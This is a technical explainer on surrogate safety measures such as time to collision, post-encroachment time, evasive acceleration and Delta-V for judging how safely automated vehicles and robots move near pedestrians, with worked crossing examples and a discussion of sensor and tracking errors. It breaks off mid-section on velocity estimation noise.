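# Surrogate safety measures and trajectory prediction for robots and vehicles near people

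## What surrogate safety measures are and why they are needed

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that engineers compute from ordinary traffic encounters, most of which end without a crash, and use as a stand-in for crash risk. The best known is time to collision, the time left until two road users touch if both move as predicted. Traffic engineers began developing such measures in the 1960s to find dangerous junctions without waiting for injury records to accumulate. Similarly, people who assess automated vehicles and mobile robots have to judge whether a machine is safe near people before there are enough injuries to estimate the risk from them.

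### The arithmetic of rare events

If every mile carries the same small probability $F$ of a death, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$, which is very nearly $e^{-Fn}$. When a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death, an assessor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate $F$ for which this chance is below 0.05. The chance equals 0.05 when $Fn = -\ln 0.05$, or about 3, so the upper bound on the death rate is about $3/n$ per mile.

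*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, compares this bound with the death rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. For the bound to match that rate, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death. The table gives the report's results for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, with the time 100 cars would need, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

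| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
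| A rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles are enough only if no one is killed. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million by the same reasoning, and even a record with no deaths supports only the claim that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. On the same schedule, 2,000 cars would finish the 275 million miles in under eight months but would still need about 26 years for the 11 billion.

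The benchmark counts everyone who dies in a motor vehicle crash, including occupants. Pedestrian deaths are only part of that total, so a test that counted them alone would need more miles. A delivery robot on a pavement has no obvious human rate to match.

The arithmetic also assumes that $F$ stays constant. Developers change the software and the streets change, so miles driven before a change count only to the extent that someone can argue the change made no difference. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety researchers, concedes that this assumption is normally wrong, but defends the arithmetic because a claim that fails under ideal conditions is certainly overoptimistic under real ones. The contributor suggests it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to whatever confidence the developer could justify beforehand.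 That seems right, and it leaves room for evidence other than crash counts.

Traffic engineers had the same problem at single junctions. In *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, a manual for roadside observers, Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) explain that a site's yearly crash count fluctuates even when nothing there has changed, and that by the time there are enough crashes to analyse, the traffic usually has changed. Many crashes go unreported, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists, and crash reports record the outcome but little about how it happened. Laureshyn and Várhelyi also object on ethical grounds that relying on crash counts requires people to suffer before anyone can draw conclusions.

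### From brake lights to the safety pyramid

The first systematic alternative came from General Motors' research laboratories. Perkins and Harris (1967), in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, defined more than twenty kinds of "traffic conflict" at intersections, which observers recognised by evasive actions such as braking and swerving. According to Svensson (1998), in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective*, their task was to determine whether General Motors cars performed differently from other makes. The technique therefore began as a way to evaluate vehicles, but it was later used mainly to diagnose problems with road layouts.

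Grayson, Hydén and colleagues (1984) point out in *The Malmö Study* that brake lights come on in routine slowing as well as in emergency stops, so a count of them mixes trivial events with serious ones. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring the time remaining until two vehicles would collide. This time falls as the vehicles approach each other and rises again once one of them brakes or swerves. Hayward used the lowest value to measure how close the encounter came to a crash.

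In 1977 researchers from several countries met in Oslo to compare methods, and Amundsen and Hydén (1977) collected their papers in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Traffic Conflicts*. The researchers agreed to define a conflict as an observable situation in which road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged". Another version of the definition is stricter and requires a collision to be "imminent". Teams still differed on what to measure. When teams from nine countries applied their methods at three intersections in Malmö in 1983, some estimated time to collision, some estimated the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and others judged how violent the evasive action was. Their severity scores nevertheless lined up along a common scale, and Svensson reports that the minimum time to collision explained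 that scale better than anything else.

An indicator is a specific surrogate measure calculated with a formula. Researchers now usually define a conflict as an encounter in which an indicator passes a stated threshold but no collision occurs.

Why should such encounters tell anyone about crashes? The usual answer is a picture that Christer Hydén, of Lund University, drew in 1987, and that has a forerunner in H. W. Heinrich's triangle of industrial accidents. Hydén stacked traffic events in a pyramid, the common and harmless ones at the bottom and the rare and grave ones at the top:

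- *Undisturbed passages*: the road users pass independently of each other.
- *Potential conflicts*: their routes cross, and they adjust to each other early and smoothly.
- *Slight conflicts*: they are on a collision course, and one of them takes evasive action with the situation under control.
- *Serious conflicts*: the evasive action starts late, and the encounter could easily have ended in a crash.
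- *Accidents*: the evasive action comes too late or not at all.

If the ratios between the layers were known, an assessor could count events in a lower layer and calculate how often those in the top layer occur. Events in the lower layers are more frequent. Svensson reproduces figures from the United States and Finland in which an average driver has a near-accident about once a month, an accident every 7.5 years and a fatal accident every 2,000 years. Serious conflicts, by the Swedish definition, are between 1,000 and 30,000 times as frequent as injury accidents in police records. Because this range is so wide, no single ratio of conflicts to injuries can be applied to every place and every kind of road user, and establishing a ratio for a given use requires a comparison with crash data.

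Svensson also found that interactions sorted by severity do not always form a pyramid. Svensson graded interactions between drivers and pedestrians at two intersections with traffic signals and one without, using speed and the time left when evasive action began. Most interactions fell between the mild and severe extremes, forming a bulge. For cars driving straight ahead, this bulge was narrow and at fairly high severity at the intersection without signals, but wider and at lower severity at a signalised intersection. Svensson concluded that the narrow bulge seemed to protect against the most severe events, probably because frequent, moderately tense encounters keep people alert, whereas an occasional disaster remained possible where many interactions were mild. Three intersections are weak evidence for this explanation, but they are enough to show that a place with more mildly severe encounters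 is not necessarily more dangerous.

### A motion model and a formula

A conflict, by definition, did not end in a crash, so calling it dangerous is a claim about what would have happened had things gone differently. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, makes this point about the field's working definitions. The Oslo definition includes the words "if their movements remain unchanged", so applying it requires predicting what would happen if the road users kept moving as they were.

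Mohamed and Saunier (2013), in *The Influence of Motion Prediction Methods on Surrogate Safety Measures*, point out that deciding whether two road users are on a collision course requires a rule for predicting where each will go. This rule is called the motion model, and two road users are on a collision course if they will collide when both move as the chosen model predicts. Most analyses use the constant-velocity model, which assumes that speed and direction stay the same, but Mohamed and Saunier complain that analysts rarely specify or justify this choice.

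A measure of this kind thus has two parts, a motion model and a formula that turns the predicted paths into a number. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian who is starting to cross 20 m ahead. At constant velocity, the car reaches the pedestrian's path in 20/8 = 2.5 seconds. If the pedestrian, walking on at the same pace, will be in front of the car at that moment, the two are on a collision course and the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If the model instead assumes that the driver brakes at 4 m/s², the car stops after 8 m, so the model predicts no contact and the time to collision is undefined. It is also undefined if the model assumes that the pedestrian notices the car and steps back. The result depends on the motion model, even when the scene and the formula stay the same.

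Post-encroachment time, the gap that some of the Malmö teams estimated, is a partial exception. An analyst can measure it without any prediction from a recording of both road users passing the same patch of ground, but only after the encounter is over.

De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023) point out in *PRISMA* that each surrogate measure rests on assumptions about how people and vehicles will move, and applies only where those assumptions hold. They add that no one knows how to observe the true risk of an encounter, so when two indicators disagree about a scene, there is no reference value to check them against.

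Robots and vehicles also make this sort of prediction themselves. Their planner, the part that decides where to move next, has to anticipate everyone else's path to choose a safe one. Mohamed and Saunier note that a robot knows its own goal, whereas an outside observer usually has to guess it. Not knowing the goal can mislead an assessor. In the crossing example, an assessor who assumes constant velocity counts the car as being on a collision course until it begins to slow, even if its planner has already decided to stop.

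### Diagnosing a place, scoring a machine, triggering an action

People use surrogate measures for at least three jobs, and a measure that suits one can fail at another.

Engineers have traditionally used surrogate safety measures to diagnose particular places, for example to find out what goes wrong at a junction or whether a new layout has helped. Svensson describes a trial of a buffer zone in front of a pedestrian crossing, which was meant to make drivers stop earlier and give way more often. Observers counted serious conflicts before and after and found no change. Speeds and yielding had not changed either, so the engineers could turn to better ideas without waiting years for crash data. Such a comparison is still valid if the indicator exaggerates the danger, as long as it does so by the same amount before and after. Grayson and colleagues go further, arguing that the technique should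 be judged by whether it detects safety problems, regardless of how well it predicts accident numbers. The comparison also requires enough conflicts, which are rarer on safer roads. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that 30 hours of observation at a site used to be sufficient, while more recent work finds 75 to 80 hours barely enough.

A surrogate measure has to meet a higher standard when it is used to score a machine, because the things being compared move differently. A cautious vehicle that brakes early and often would do badly on a count of brake lights. Better indicators have a subtler version of the same problem. In Davis and colleagues' causal model, the ratio of crashes to conflicts depends on how well drivers take evasive action, and there is no reason to expect a machine to have the same ratio as humans. A machine that reacts very fast might have many close encounters and hardly ever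 crash. Another might stay far from everyone it detects and have almost no conflicts, but very occasionally fail to detect someone. An assessor who converts conflicts into expected crashes at the human rate will overestimate crashes for the first machine and underestimate them for the second.

PRISMA partly solves this problem because the assessor can include a model of the automated driving system itself in the calculation, but this requires a usable model. A learned planner makes its decisions with a trained neural network, so an assessor has no written rules to check. But those decisions result in movements, so even without access to the network, anyone with a camera can measure how fast the vehicle moved and how close it came to a person.

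A measure used to trigger a real-time action, such as a warning or an emergency stop, must be available early enough to act on. The minimum time to collision and post-encroachment time are useless for this, because both become known only when it is too late. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, therefore judge a measure by its timeliness as well as its accuracy. They trained a measure on everyday driving and tested it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. Its basic version gave a median of 2.6 seconds in which to prevent the collision. A car at 8 m/s covers about 21 m in that time, slightly more than the gap in the crossing example. False alarms also do more harm here than in the other two uses. A study comparing a site before and after a change can tolerate a steady rate of false alarms, because they occur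 in both periods, but a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who was never going to step out endangers whoever is following.

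## Choosing an indicator and computing it

Common indicators measure different things, such as the time left before contact, the time between two arrivals at the same point, or the braking needed to avoid a collision. They can therefore give conflicting assessments of a scene even when they use the same motion model. The calculations below all assume constant velocity, so any disagreement between their results comes from the formulas.

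In the crossing example, the car is 2 m wide and 4.5 m long. It starts with its front at x = 0 and drives along the line y = 0 at 8 m/s. The pedestrian, modelled as a 0.6 m square, starts with their centre at x = 20 m, y = −3 m and walks towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s. They are in the car's path while their centre is within 1.3 m of the car's centre line (half the car's width plus half the pedestrian's), which is from 1.21 s to 3.07 s after the start.

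### Time to collision in one and two dimensions

The original formula is for one vehicle following another in a lane:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{follow}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the bumpers in metres, the speeds are in metres per second and TTC is in seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, there is no predicted contact and TTC is undefined, though software often stores it as infinity. A variant called modified TTC includes acceleration, which matters in stop-and-go traffic.

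The pedestrian in the crossing example has no speed along the road, so the formula gives 19.7/8 = 2.46 s, slightly less than the rough figure of 2.5 s because it accounts for the size of the bodies. But it would also give 2.46 s for a pedestrian standing on the kerb, so the calculation has to include sideways movement for anything other than a queue of traffic.

*Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) treats a collision as an overlap between the ground areas that two bodies occupy. In two dimensions, TTC is then the earliest predicted moment of overlap, and the one-lane formula is a special case. For a car and a pedestrian moving at right angles there are two candidates, contact with the front of the car and contact with its side:

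$$t_{\text{front}} = \frac{x_p - r - x_c}{v_c}, \qquad t_{\text{side}} = \frac{|y_p| - w/2 - r}{v_p}$$

The car has its front at $x_c$, width $w$ and speed $v_c$. The pedestrian is at $(x_p, y_p)$, with half-width $r$ and speed $v_p$. The front time counts only if the pedestrian is in the car's path at that moment, and the side time counts only if the car is alongside the pedestrian then. TTC is the smaller of the times that count.

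In the example, the car's front arrives after 2.46 s, when the pedestrian's centre is at y = 0.45 m, well inside the path, so TTC is 2.46 s. The side time of 1.21 s doesn't count because the car is still about 10 m away then. A slower pedestrian, moving at 0.6 m/s, would reach the path after 2.83 s, while the car was passing, and would walk into its side, so TTC would be 2.83 s.

Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, point out that an existing two-dimensional time-to-collision formula assumes both vehicles face the same way, which fails at junctions and roundabouts. They correct this by rotating one vehicle's dimensions and velocity into the other's coordinates, and they also extend the method to lorries with trailers. In 30 simulated scenarios, their method identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, while the existing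 formula identified 7.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that one-dimensional TTC values can be off by roughly 20% even when TTC is below 1.5 s. At a TTC of 1.5 s, a 20% error is 0.3 s, or 2.4 m of road for a car at 8 m/s.

### When the paths just miss

If the pedestrian instead walks at 1.9 m/s, they leave the car's path after 2.26 s. The car arrives 0.20 s later and passes them with a gap of 0.38 m. TTC is undefined, although few people would call this safe.

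A pedestrian walking at 1.74 m/s has a TTC of 2.46 s, but one walking at 1.75 m/s has none, so an error of a few centimetres per second in the measured speed can leave a pedestrian on a collision course with no TTC. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, classes an indicator as invalid for any input on which it is undefined, and by that standard TTC is invalid for the faster walker. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticises time-based measures for treating only colliding parties as critical.

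Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017), in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events*, note that most situations that trained observers identify as collision courses turn out to have a small time margin instead when measured more accurately. They also cite Svensson's observation that drivers take the same evasive action when they are about to narrowly miss each other as when they are on a collision course. An assessor who relies on TTC alone will therefore exclude many encounters that the people involved treated as dangerous.

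**Post-encroachment time (PET)** covers some of these encounters:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

For the faster walker this is 2.46 − 2.26 = 0.20 s. A value of zero means a crash. PET suits recordings of crossings and junctions, but the analyst has to define the patch of ground that both parties use. If the analyst treats the pedestrian as a point, the pedestrian leaves the path after 2.11 s and the car reaches it after 2.50 s. PET then nearly doubles to 0.39 s, so two studies that treat body size differently can't use the same threshold.

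PET also does not show how the gap arose. A driver who brakes violently and then waits may produce a PET of several seconds. If the pedestrian jumps back to the kerb before entering the patch, there is no PET.

**Time advantage (TAdv)** is the predicted version of PET. At each moment, the analyst projects both parties forward and computes the time gap that would result. TAdv is 0.20 s for the faster walker throughout the approach, and zero for anyone on a collision course. It is a good measure of how narrow a pass will be but not of how soon it will happen, because a car on a collision course has the same TAdv at 100 m as at 10 m.

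Laureshyn and his co-workers proposed **T2** to deal with this. T2 is the predicted time until the later of the two parties reaches the point where their paths cross. It equals TTC on a collision course and is still defined when the parties narrowly miss, so it doesn't jump between the two walkers but is 2.46 s for both. Analysts stop calculating T2 once the first party has left the patch, so its last value for the faster walker is 0.20 s, the same as PET. T2 works well with time advantage because T2 gives the time available to act and time advantage gives the predicted margin.

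**Projected time to collision (PTTC)** avoids undefined values in a cruder way. It divides the distance between the two parties by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

$$\text{PTTC} = -\frac{\|\mathbf p\|^2}{\mathbf p \cdot \mathbf v}$$

The vectors $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf v$ are the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. *Perceived Time To Collision as Public Space Users’ Discomfort Metric* (Jafari and Liu, 2024) calls this quantity perceived time to collision (PTTC) and proposes it as a measure of discomfort. In the example, $\mathbf p = (20, -3)$ and $\mathbf v = (-8, 1.4)$, so PTTC is 409/164.2 = 2.49 s. At the faster walking speed it is 2.47 s.

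So PTTC changes only slightly, and in the wrong direction, when the pedestrian goes from being hit to being missed. It is 2.56 s for a pedestrian who stands still on the kerb. As the car drives past this bystander, PTTC falls to a minimum and then rises. For a straight pass at sideways distance $c$ and relative speed $v$, the minimum is $2c/v$, which here is 0.75 s. An assessor who counted every PTTC below 1 s would therefore count everyone standing within 4 m of the car's centre line, whether or not they intended to cross.

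PTTC is still useful in a crowded hall. People and robots there have no lanes and change direction constantly, so a straight-line prediction of contact is unreliable, and an indicator that always has a value during an approach is convenient. But PTTC measures only approach, so it can't establish that two parties were about to collide.

### The braking an encounter demands

A time in seconds leaves open whether the car can still stop. The usual remedy is the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, often shortened to DRAC:

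$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{(v_{\text{follow}} - v_{\text{lead}})^2}{2d}$$

The unit is m/s². The pedestrian in the crossing example has no speed along the road, so the value is 8²/(2 × 19.7) = 1.62 m/s², which is gentle braking. If nobody reacts, it rises to 4.0 m/s² by one second before contact.

For an obstacle with no speed along the road, DRAC equals the car's speed divided by twice the TTC. At the same TTC, a faster car therefore has to brake harder, sometimes much harder. This is the main reason to report DRAC alongside TTC.

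The formula assumes that the driver brakes immediately. If the driver takes one second to react, the car covers 8 m first and the required deceleration rises to 2.74 m/s². The formula also assumes that the car has to stop short of the pedestrian, but slowing down may be enough. The pedestrian leaves the car's path after 3.07 s, and a car braking at 1.03 m/s² arrives just after that. *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking* describes a measure of this sort, deceleration to safety time, which researchers introduced specifically for vehicle-pedestrian encounters.

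Which figure is better depends on how confident the assessor is that the pedestrian will keep walking. The lower one assumes that the pedestrian will be out of the way when the car arrives, but the pedestrian might stop in the middle of the road, so 1.62 m/s² seems the safer default. Neither figure accounts for the faster walker, since a car that isn't on a collision course needs no braking.

### Evasive acceleration

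DRAC considers only braking as a way to avoid a collision. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* that TTC and related measures have a deeper fault, which is that they describe risk in one dimension, time, although people avoid collisions in two dimensions of space. As a result, the risk implied by TTC can peak just as an encounter is resolving, after which TTC jumps to infinity.

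In the crossing example, suppose the driver brakes at a steady 1.5 m/s² from the start. This avoids a collision, because the pedestrian leaves the car's path while the car is still 2.2 m short. But TTC recalculated from the current speeds falls from 2.46 s to 1.71 s over the first 1.36 s of braking. It then becomes undefined, because at the current speeds the car would arrive too late to hit the pedestrian. The lowest TTC, which most analysts would record as the severity of the encounter, therefore occurs when the driver has slowed enough to avoid a collision.

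Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a recording of two cars merging at a junction. When two-dimensional TTC reached its lowest value, 1.64 s, one driver had already yielded and hardly any further action was needed.

Their alternative, evasive acceleration (EA), is the smallest constant relative acceleration that avoids contact:

$$\text{EA} = \min_{\mathbf a} \|\mathbf a\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf r(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf a s^2 \notin C \ \text{ for } 0 \le s \le T$$

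In this formula, $\mathbf r(s)$ is the predicted relative position after $s$ seconds, $C$ is the set of relative positions at which the two bodies overlap, and $T$ is how far ahead the prediction runs. The computation tries accelerations in every direction and keeps the smallest one that avoids a collision within $T$. In the merging case, EA peaked at 1.21 m/s² and had fallen to 0.07 m/s² by the time two-dimensional TTC reached its minimum. In a crash between two cars in Hunan, EA was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 s before impact and 31.97 m/s² at 0.1 s, far more than a car can achieve.

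In the crossing example, EA is 0.27 m/s². It falls smoothly as the pedestrian's speed increases, reaching about 0.04 m/s² at 1.7 m/s and zero at 1.75 m/s, so it does not jump between a collision and a miss. In the braking case, EA falls smoothly to zero as the driver slows down, over the same 1.36 s in which TTC gets worse.

But 0.27 m/s² is much smaller than the 1.03 m/s² of braking that the car would need on its own, because nearly all of this acceleration is sideways. The pedestrian could supply it by hurrying a little, or the car by steering slightly away. EA describes the pair, so its value is the same no matter who acts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they give acceleration the same weight in every direction. This simplification is tolerable for two cars on a wide road, but when a car approaches someone who is looking at a phone, it amounts to counting on help from the person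 at risk. An assessor who wants to know what the machine had to do should compute the minimum acceleration over the machine's own options.

EA removes the jump in TTC, but its other weakness is that it is zero once the predicted paths miss, as with the faster walker. It then can't distinguish a gap of 0.2 s from one of 20 s, so time advantage is still necessary.

Like TTC, EA depends on a motion model, so Cheng and colleagues overstate slightly when they call it free of adjustable parameters. Their published value is the average over four combinations of straight-line motion and steady turning.

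### Testing evasive acceleration against crashes

Cheng and colleagues compared EA with other indicators on 658 reconstructed crashes from a Chinese database and 44,180 encounters without a crash, recorded in Germany, China and the United States. Their main score was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The true positive rate is the share of crash cases in which the indicator passes the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen crash case gets a higher risk value than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for random guessing.

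In this test, the crash cases were moments between 1.5 s and 0.1 s before impact, up to 15 for each crash. Each harmless case was the worst moment of a harmless encounter, which makes the comparison demanding. EA scored 0.934, and the other indicators scored between 0.458 and 0.865. A score below 0.5 means the indicator usually ranked the crash moment as less risky than the worst moment of a harmless encounter. When the window began 2 s before impact, EA scored 0.875 and the runner-up, two-dimensional TTC, scored 0.795.

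AUROC summarises all thresholds, including ones too lax to use, and does not account for how rare crashes are. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless encounters, EA detected 76% of the crash moments and two-dimensional TTC detected 48%. But if one encounter in 100,000 led to a crash, a 1% false positive rate would still mean about 1,000 false alarms for every crash.

At the same thresholds, the median time between a lasting warning and the impact was 1.2 s for EA, 0.6 s for two-dimensional TTC and 0.4 s for ordinary TTC. At 8 m/s, a warning 1.2 s before impact leaves a car 9.6 m to stop, which requires braking at 3.3 m/s² if braking starts at once. A 0.6 s warning would require 6.7 m/s², which is close to emergency braking.

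EA's advantage may well be smaller elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues selected the harmless encounters partly by requiring that TTC, or one of two related measures, fell to 5 s or less. This meant that every harmless encounter looked somewhat dangerous according to the indicators EA was compared with, but they applied no such filter based on EA. The crashes and the harmless encounters also came from different recordings, so some of the separation may reflect differences in data collection and reconstruction. EA's inventors, who are seeking a patent on part of the calculation, ran the test.

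For use near people, the most important number is how many of the 658 crashes involved a pedestrian, which isn't in the article's main text. An earlier study of the same database, *How would autonomous vehicles behave in real-world crash scenarios?* (2024), allows only a rough inference. It covered 453 crashes involving 596 passenger cars, so at least 310 of the crashes must have involved just one passenger car. The other party in those crashes could have been a lorry, motorcycle, bicycle or pedestrian.

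Cheng and colleagues analysed encounters between vehicles and pedestrians separately and found that EA again gave the earliest warnings. Their explanation is plausible. People often walk close to cars safely, which produces many low TTC values, so a TTC threshold strict enough to exclude these cases triggers only just before impact. But without a count of the crashes, we can't tell whether this result is based on ten or two hundred. The figure of 0.934 applies to a mixture of crashes, each involving a passenger vehicle, so an assessor shouldn't quote it as EA's accuracy for pedestrians, still less for a delivery robot on a pavement. EA is promising for those uses but still needs separate testing.

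### Adding the severity of an impact

Suppose a second car approaches the same crossing at 16 m/s, from twice as far away. Its front would reach the pedestrian in 39.4/16 = 2.46 s, so its TTC is the same as the first car's. Time advantage and T2 are also the same, and EA rises only from 0.27 to 0.28 m/s². Yet the second car would hit the pedestrian at twice the speed, which makes severe injury more likely. Indicators of closeness in time miss this difference because dividing distance by speed gives the same result when both double. DRAC doubles to 3.25 m/s², but it measures how hard the crash is to avoid, not how much harm it would do.

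Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, supply the missing link for cars. They fitted curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian. For a pedestrian and a vehicle with the average characteristics of their sample, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of $v$ km/h is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091(v - 42.79)}}$$

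This gives 10% at 24 km/h and about 50% at 49 km/h. The car at 8 m/s (28.8 km/h) would have a 15% chance of seriously injuring or killing the pedestrian if it hit them without braking. For the car at 16 m/s the chance is 71%.

Vehicle shape also matters, mainly at higher speeds. At 56 km/h, the risk was 52% for a car of median height and 91% for a pickup truck. The sample included nobody under 16 and no impact below 5 km/h, so the curve can't be used to estimate the risk to children, or the risk from slow robots with a different shape and mass.

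Traffic engineers have several simpler ways to record speed. The Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, a program from the US Federal Highway Administration, reports the higher of the two speeds and the size of the velocity difference, $\|\mathbf v_1 - \mathbf v_2\|$. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) uses both alongside TTC and PET. In the crossing example, the velocity difference is 8.1 m/s.

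Delta-V goes a step further and estimates how much each party's velocity would change in the impact. If the two bodies stick together after contact, the change for party 1 is

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 - 2 v_1 v_2 \cos\alpha}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $\alpha$ is the angle between the directions of travel. With a car of 1,500 kg and a pedestrian of 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 7.7 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. This asymmetry is why Delta-V suits encounters between unequal parties.

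Used alone, Delta-V has the opposite defect to TTC, since it does not measure how close in time an encounter came to a collision. Laureshyn and colleagues point out that an encounter with several seconds to spare can have the same Delta-V as one with less than a second. They therefore combine Delta-V with the minimum T2 in a single indicator, Extended Delta-V.

The reason for combining them is clear if both drivers start braking at 4 m/s² with one second left. The car at 8 m/s can just stop in the 8 m it has, but the car at 16 m/s needs 32 m and has only 16 m. It hits the pedestrian at 11.3 m/s (41 km/h), which corresponds to a 34% chance of serious or fatal injury. Because the result depends on the assumed braking, an assessor has to state that assumption along with the motion model.

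### A table for choosing

Orfanou and colleagues found that researchers increasingly combine indicators of time, distance and speed, because any single indicator can miss critical encounters or flag harmless ones. For a vehicle among pedestrians, a reasonable minimum is two-dimensional TTC, time advantage, required deceleration and impact speed. All four can be computed during an encounter. Choosing thresholds for them is a separate task that needs crash data.

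The last two columns give values for the crossing example at the two walking speeds.

| Indicator | Suits | Leaves out | 1.4 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, one dimension | Following in a lane | Sideways movement | 2.46 s | 2.46 s |
| TTC, two dimensions | Crossing, turning, merging | Narrow passes | 2.46 s | undefined |
| T2 | Encounters that drift on and off a collision course | Width of the gap | 2.46 s | 2.46 s |
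| PTTC | Free movement in shared spaces | Whether the paths meet | 2.49 s | 2.47 s |
| PET | Recordings of crossings; known only afterwards | Evasive action | 0 (contact) | 0.20 s |
| Time advantage | Predicting narrow passes | How soon they happen | 0 | 0.20 s |
| Required deceleration | Whether braking is enough | Steering, reaction time | 1.62 m/s² | 0 |
| Evasive acceleration | Encounters with several ways out | Who has to act; narrow passes | 0.27 m/s² | 0 |
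| Delta-V (pedestrian) | Harm if contact occurs | Closeness to contact | 7.7 m/s | 7.8 m/s |

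## Measuring movement and projecting it at constant velocity

The crossing example gives exact positions, sizes and speeds, but on a real street an assessor has to estimate these from sensor data. Software detects the road users in each frame of a recording and links the detections of each one into a track. It then estimates size, heading and velocity from the track, and a motion model extends the path into the future. Errors in each step carry into the next, so TTC can be badly wrong even when the formula suits the scene.

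### Where the sensor stands

In their 2026 review, Salah and colleagues compare three ways of monitoring a junction. Roadside cameras are cheap and good for telling types of road user apart, but software must infer distance from pixels, which is harder in glare or darkness. LiDAR measures distance directly with laser pulses. One unit covers a full circle out to about 100 m and records no faces or number plates, though heavy rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses. Drones provide a clear view from above, but only for short flights, and wind shakes them. Salah and colleagues favour LiDAR for continuous monitoring, which seems reasonable, although they did not formally grade the quality of their 56 sources.

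A sensor on a vehicle or robot goes wherever the machine goes, but it usually sits lower than a fixed sensor, so parked cars and other people hide more of the scene. It also turns with the machine, so if the software misjudges that rotation by one degree, a pedestrian 20 m away appears 0.35 m to one side. Goldhammer, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users*, avoided both problems by mounting cameras and laser scanners 4 to 11 m above a German junction, where the cameras could locate points to within 3 cm. They expected the task to be harder from a moving car because of noise and the car's own motion.

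If the machine never detected a pedestrian, its log has no record of the encounter, so an assessor who relies only on the machine's own sensors will miss it. A roadside sensor provides an independent check.

### Broken tracks and missing bodies

Tracking software loses track of people who pass behind something, and it sometimes swaps the identities of two people who pass close together. If the two people are 1 m apart and the camera takes ten frames a second, a swap looks like a sideways jump at 10 m/s. Salah and colleagues point out that these errors tend to cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first, which is where conflicts happen. Software that scores well on standard tracking benchmarks can therefore still be unfit for safety analysis.

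Real conflicts are rare, as Steinmaßl, Beeking and colleagues (2025) note in *A framework for reliable traffic surrogate safety assessment*, so even occasional tracking errors matter. If one in every 1,000 encounters were a real conflict and tracking errors created false conflicts in another two, two thirds of the recorded conflicts would be false.

In *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2025) ran three trackers on video from a moving car and calculated TTC assuming constant velocity. All three produced more interactions and lower TTC values than the annotated tracks did, which made the traffic look more dangerous than it was. Sometimes the software joined two similar-looking road users into one track across a gap of more than four seconds. Liu and colleagues tried splitting tracks at gaps longer than one second.

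Stationary road users also caused problems, because small fluctuations in their measured positions can make them appear to be moving toward someone. Liu and colleagues therefore tested setting the velocity to zero when a track began and ended less than 2 m apart. This is sensible for parked cars, but it would also assign zero velocity to a pedestrian who came out from behind a van and was in view for one second, because they would have walked only 1.4 m.

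Another common shortcut is to treat each body as a point. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, studied turning vehicles and cyclists, and counted a collision when the centre points came within 0.8 m. In the crossing example, the centres of the car and the pedestrian come no closer than 0.88 m, so under this rule they are not on a collision course, although the front of the car would hit the pedestrian. A larger distance would catch this case, but a circle big enough to contain the whole car extends almost 1.5 m beyond each side, so people whom the car passes safely would be counted as hit. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, use rectangles of the vehicles' actual length and width for this reason.

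### Noise, projection and delay

The simplest estimate of velocity is the distance between two successive positions divided by the time between them. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the velocity error is

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

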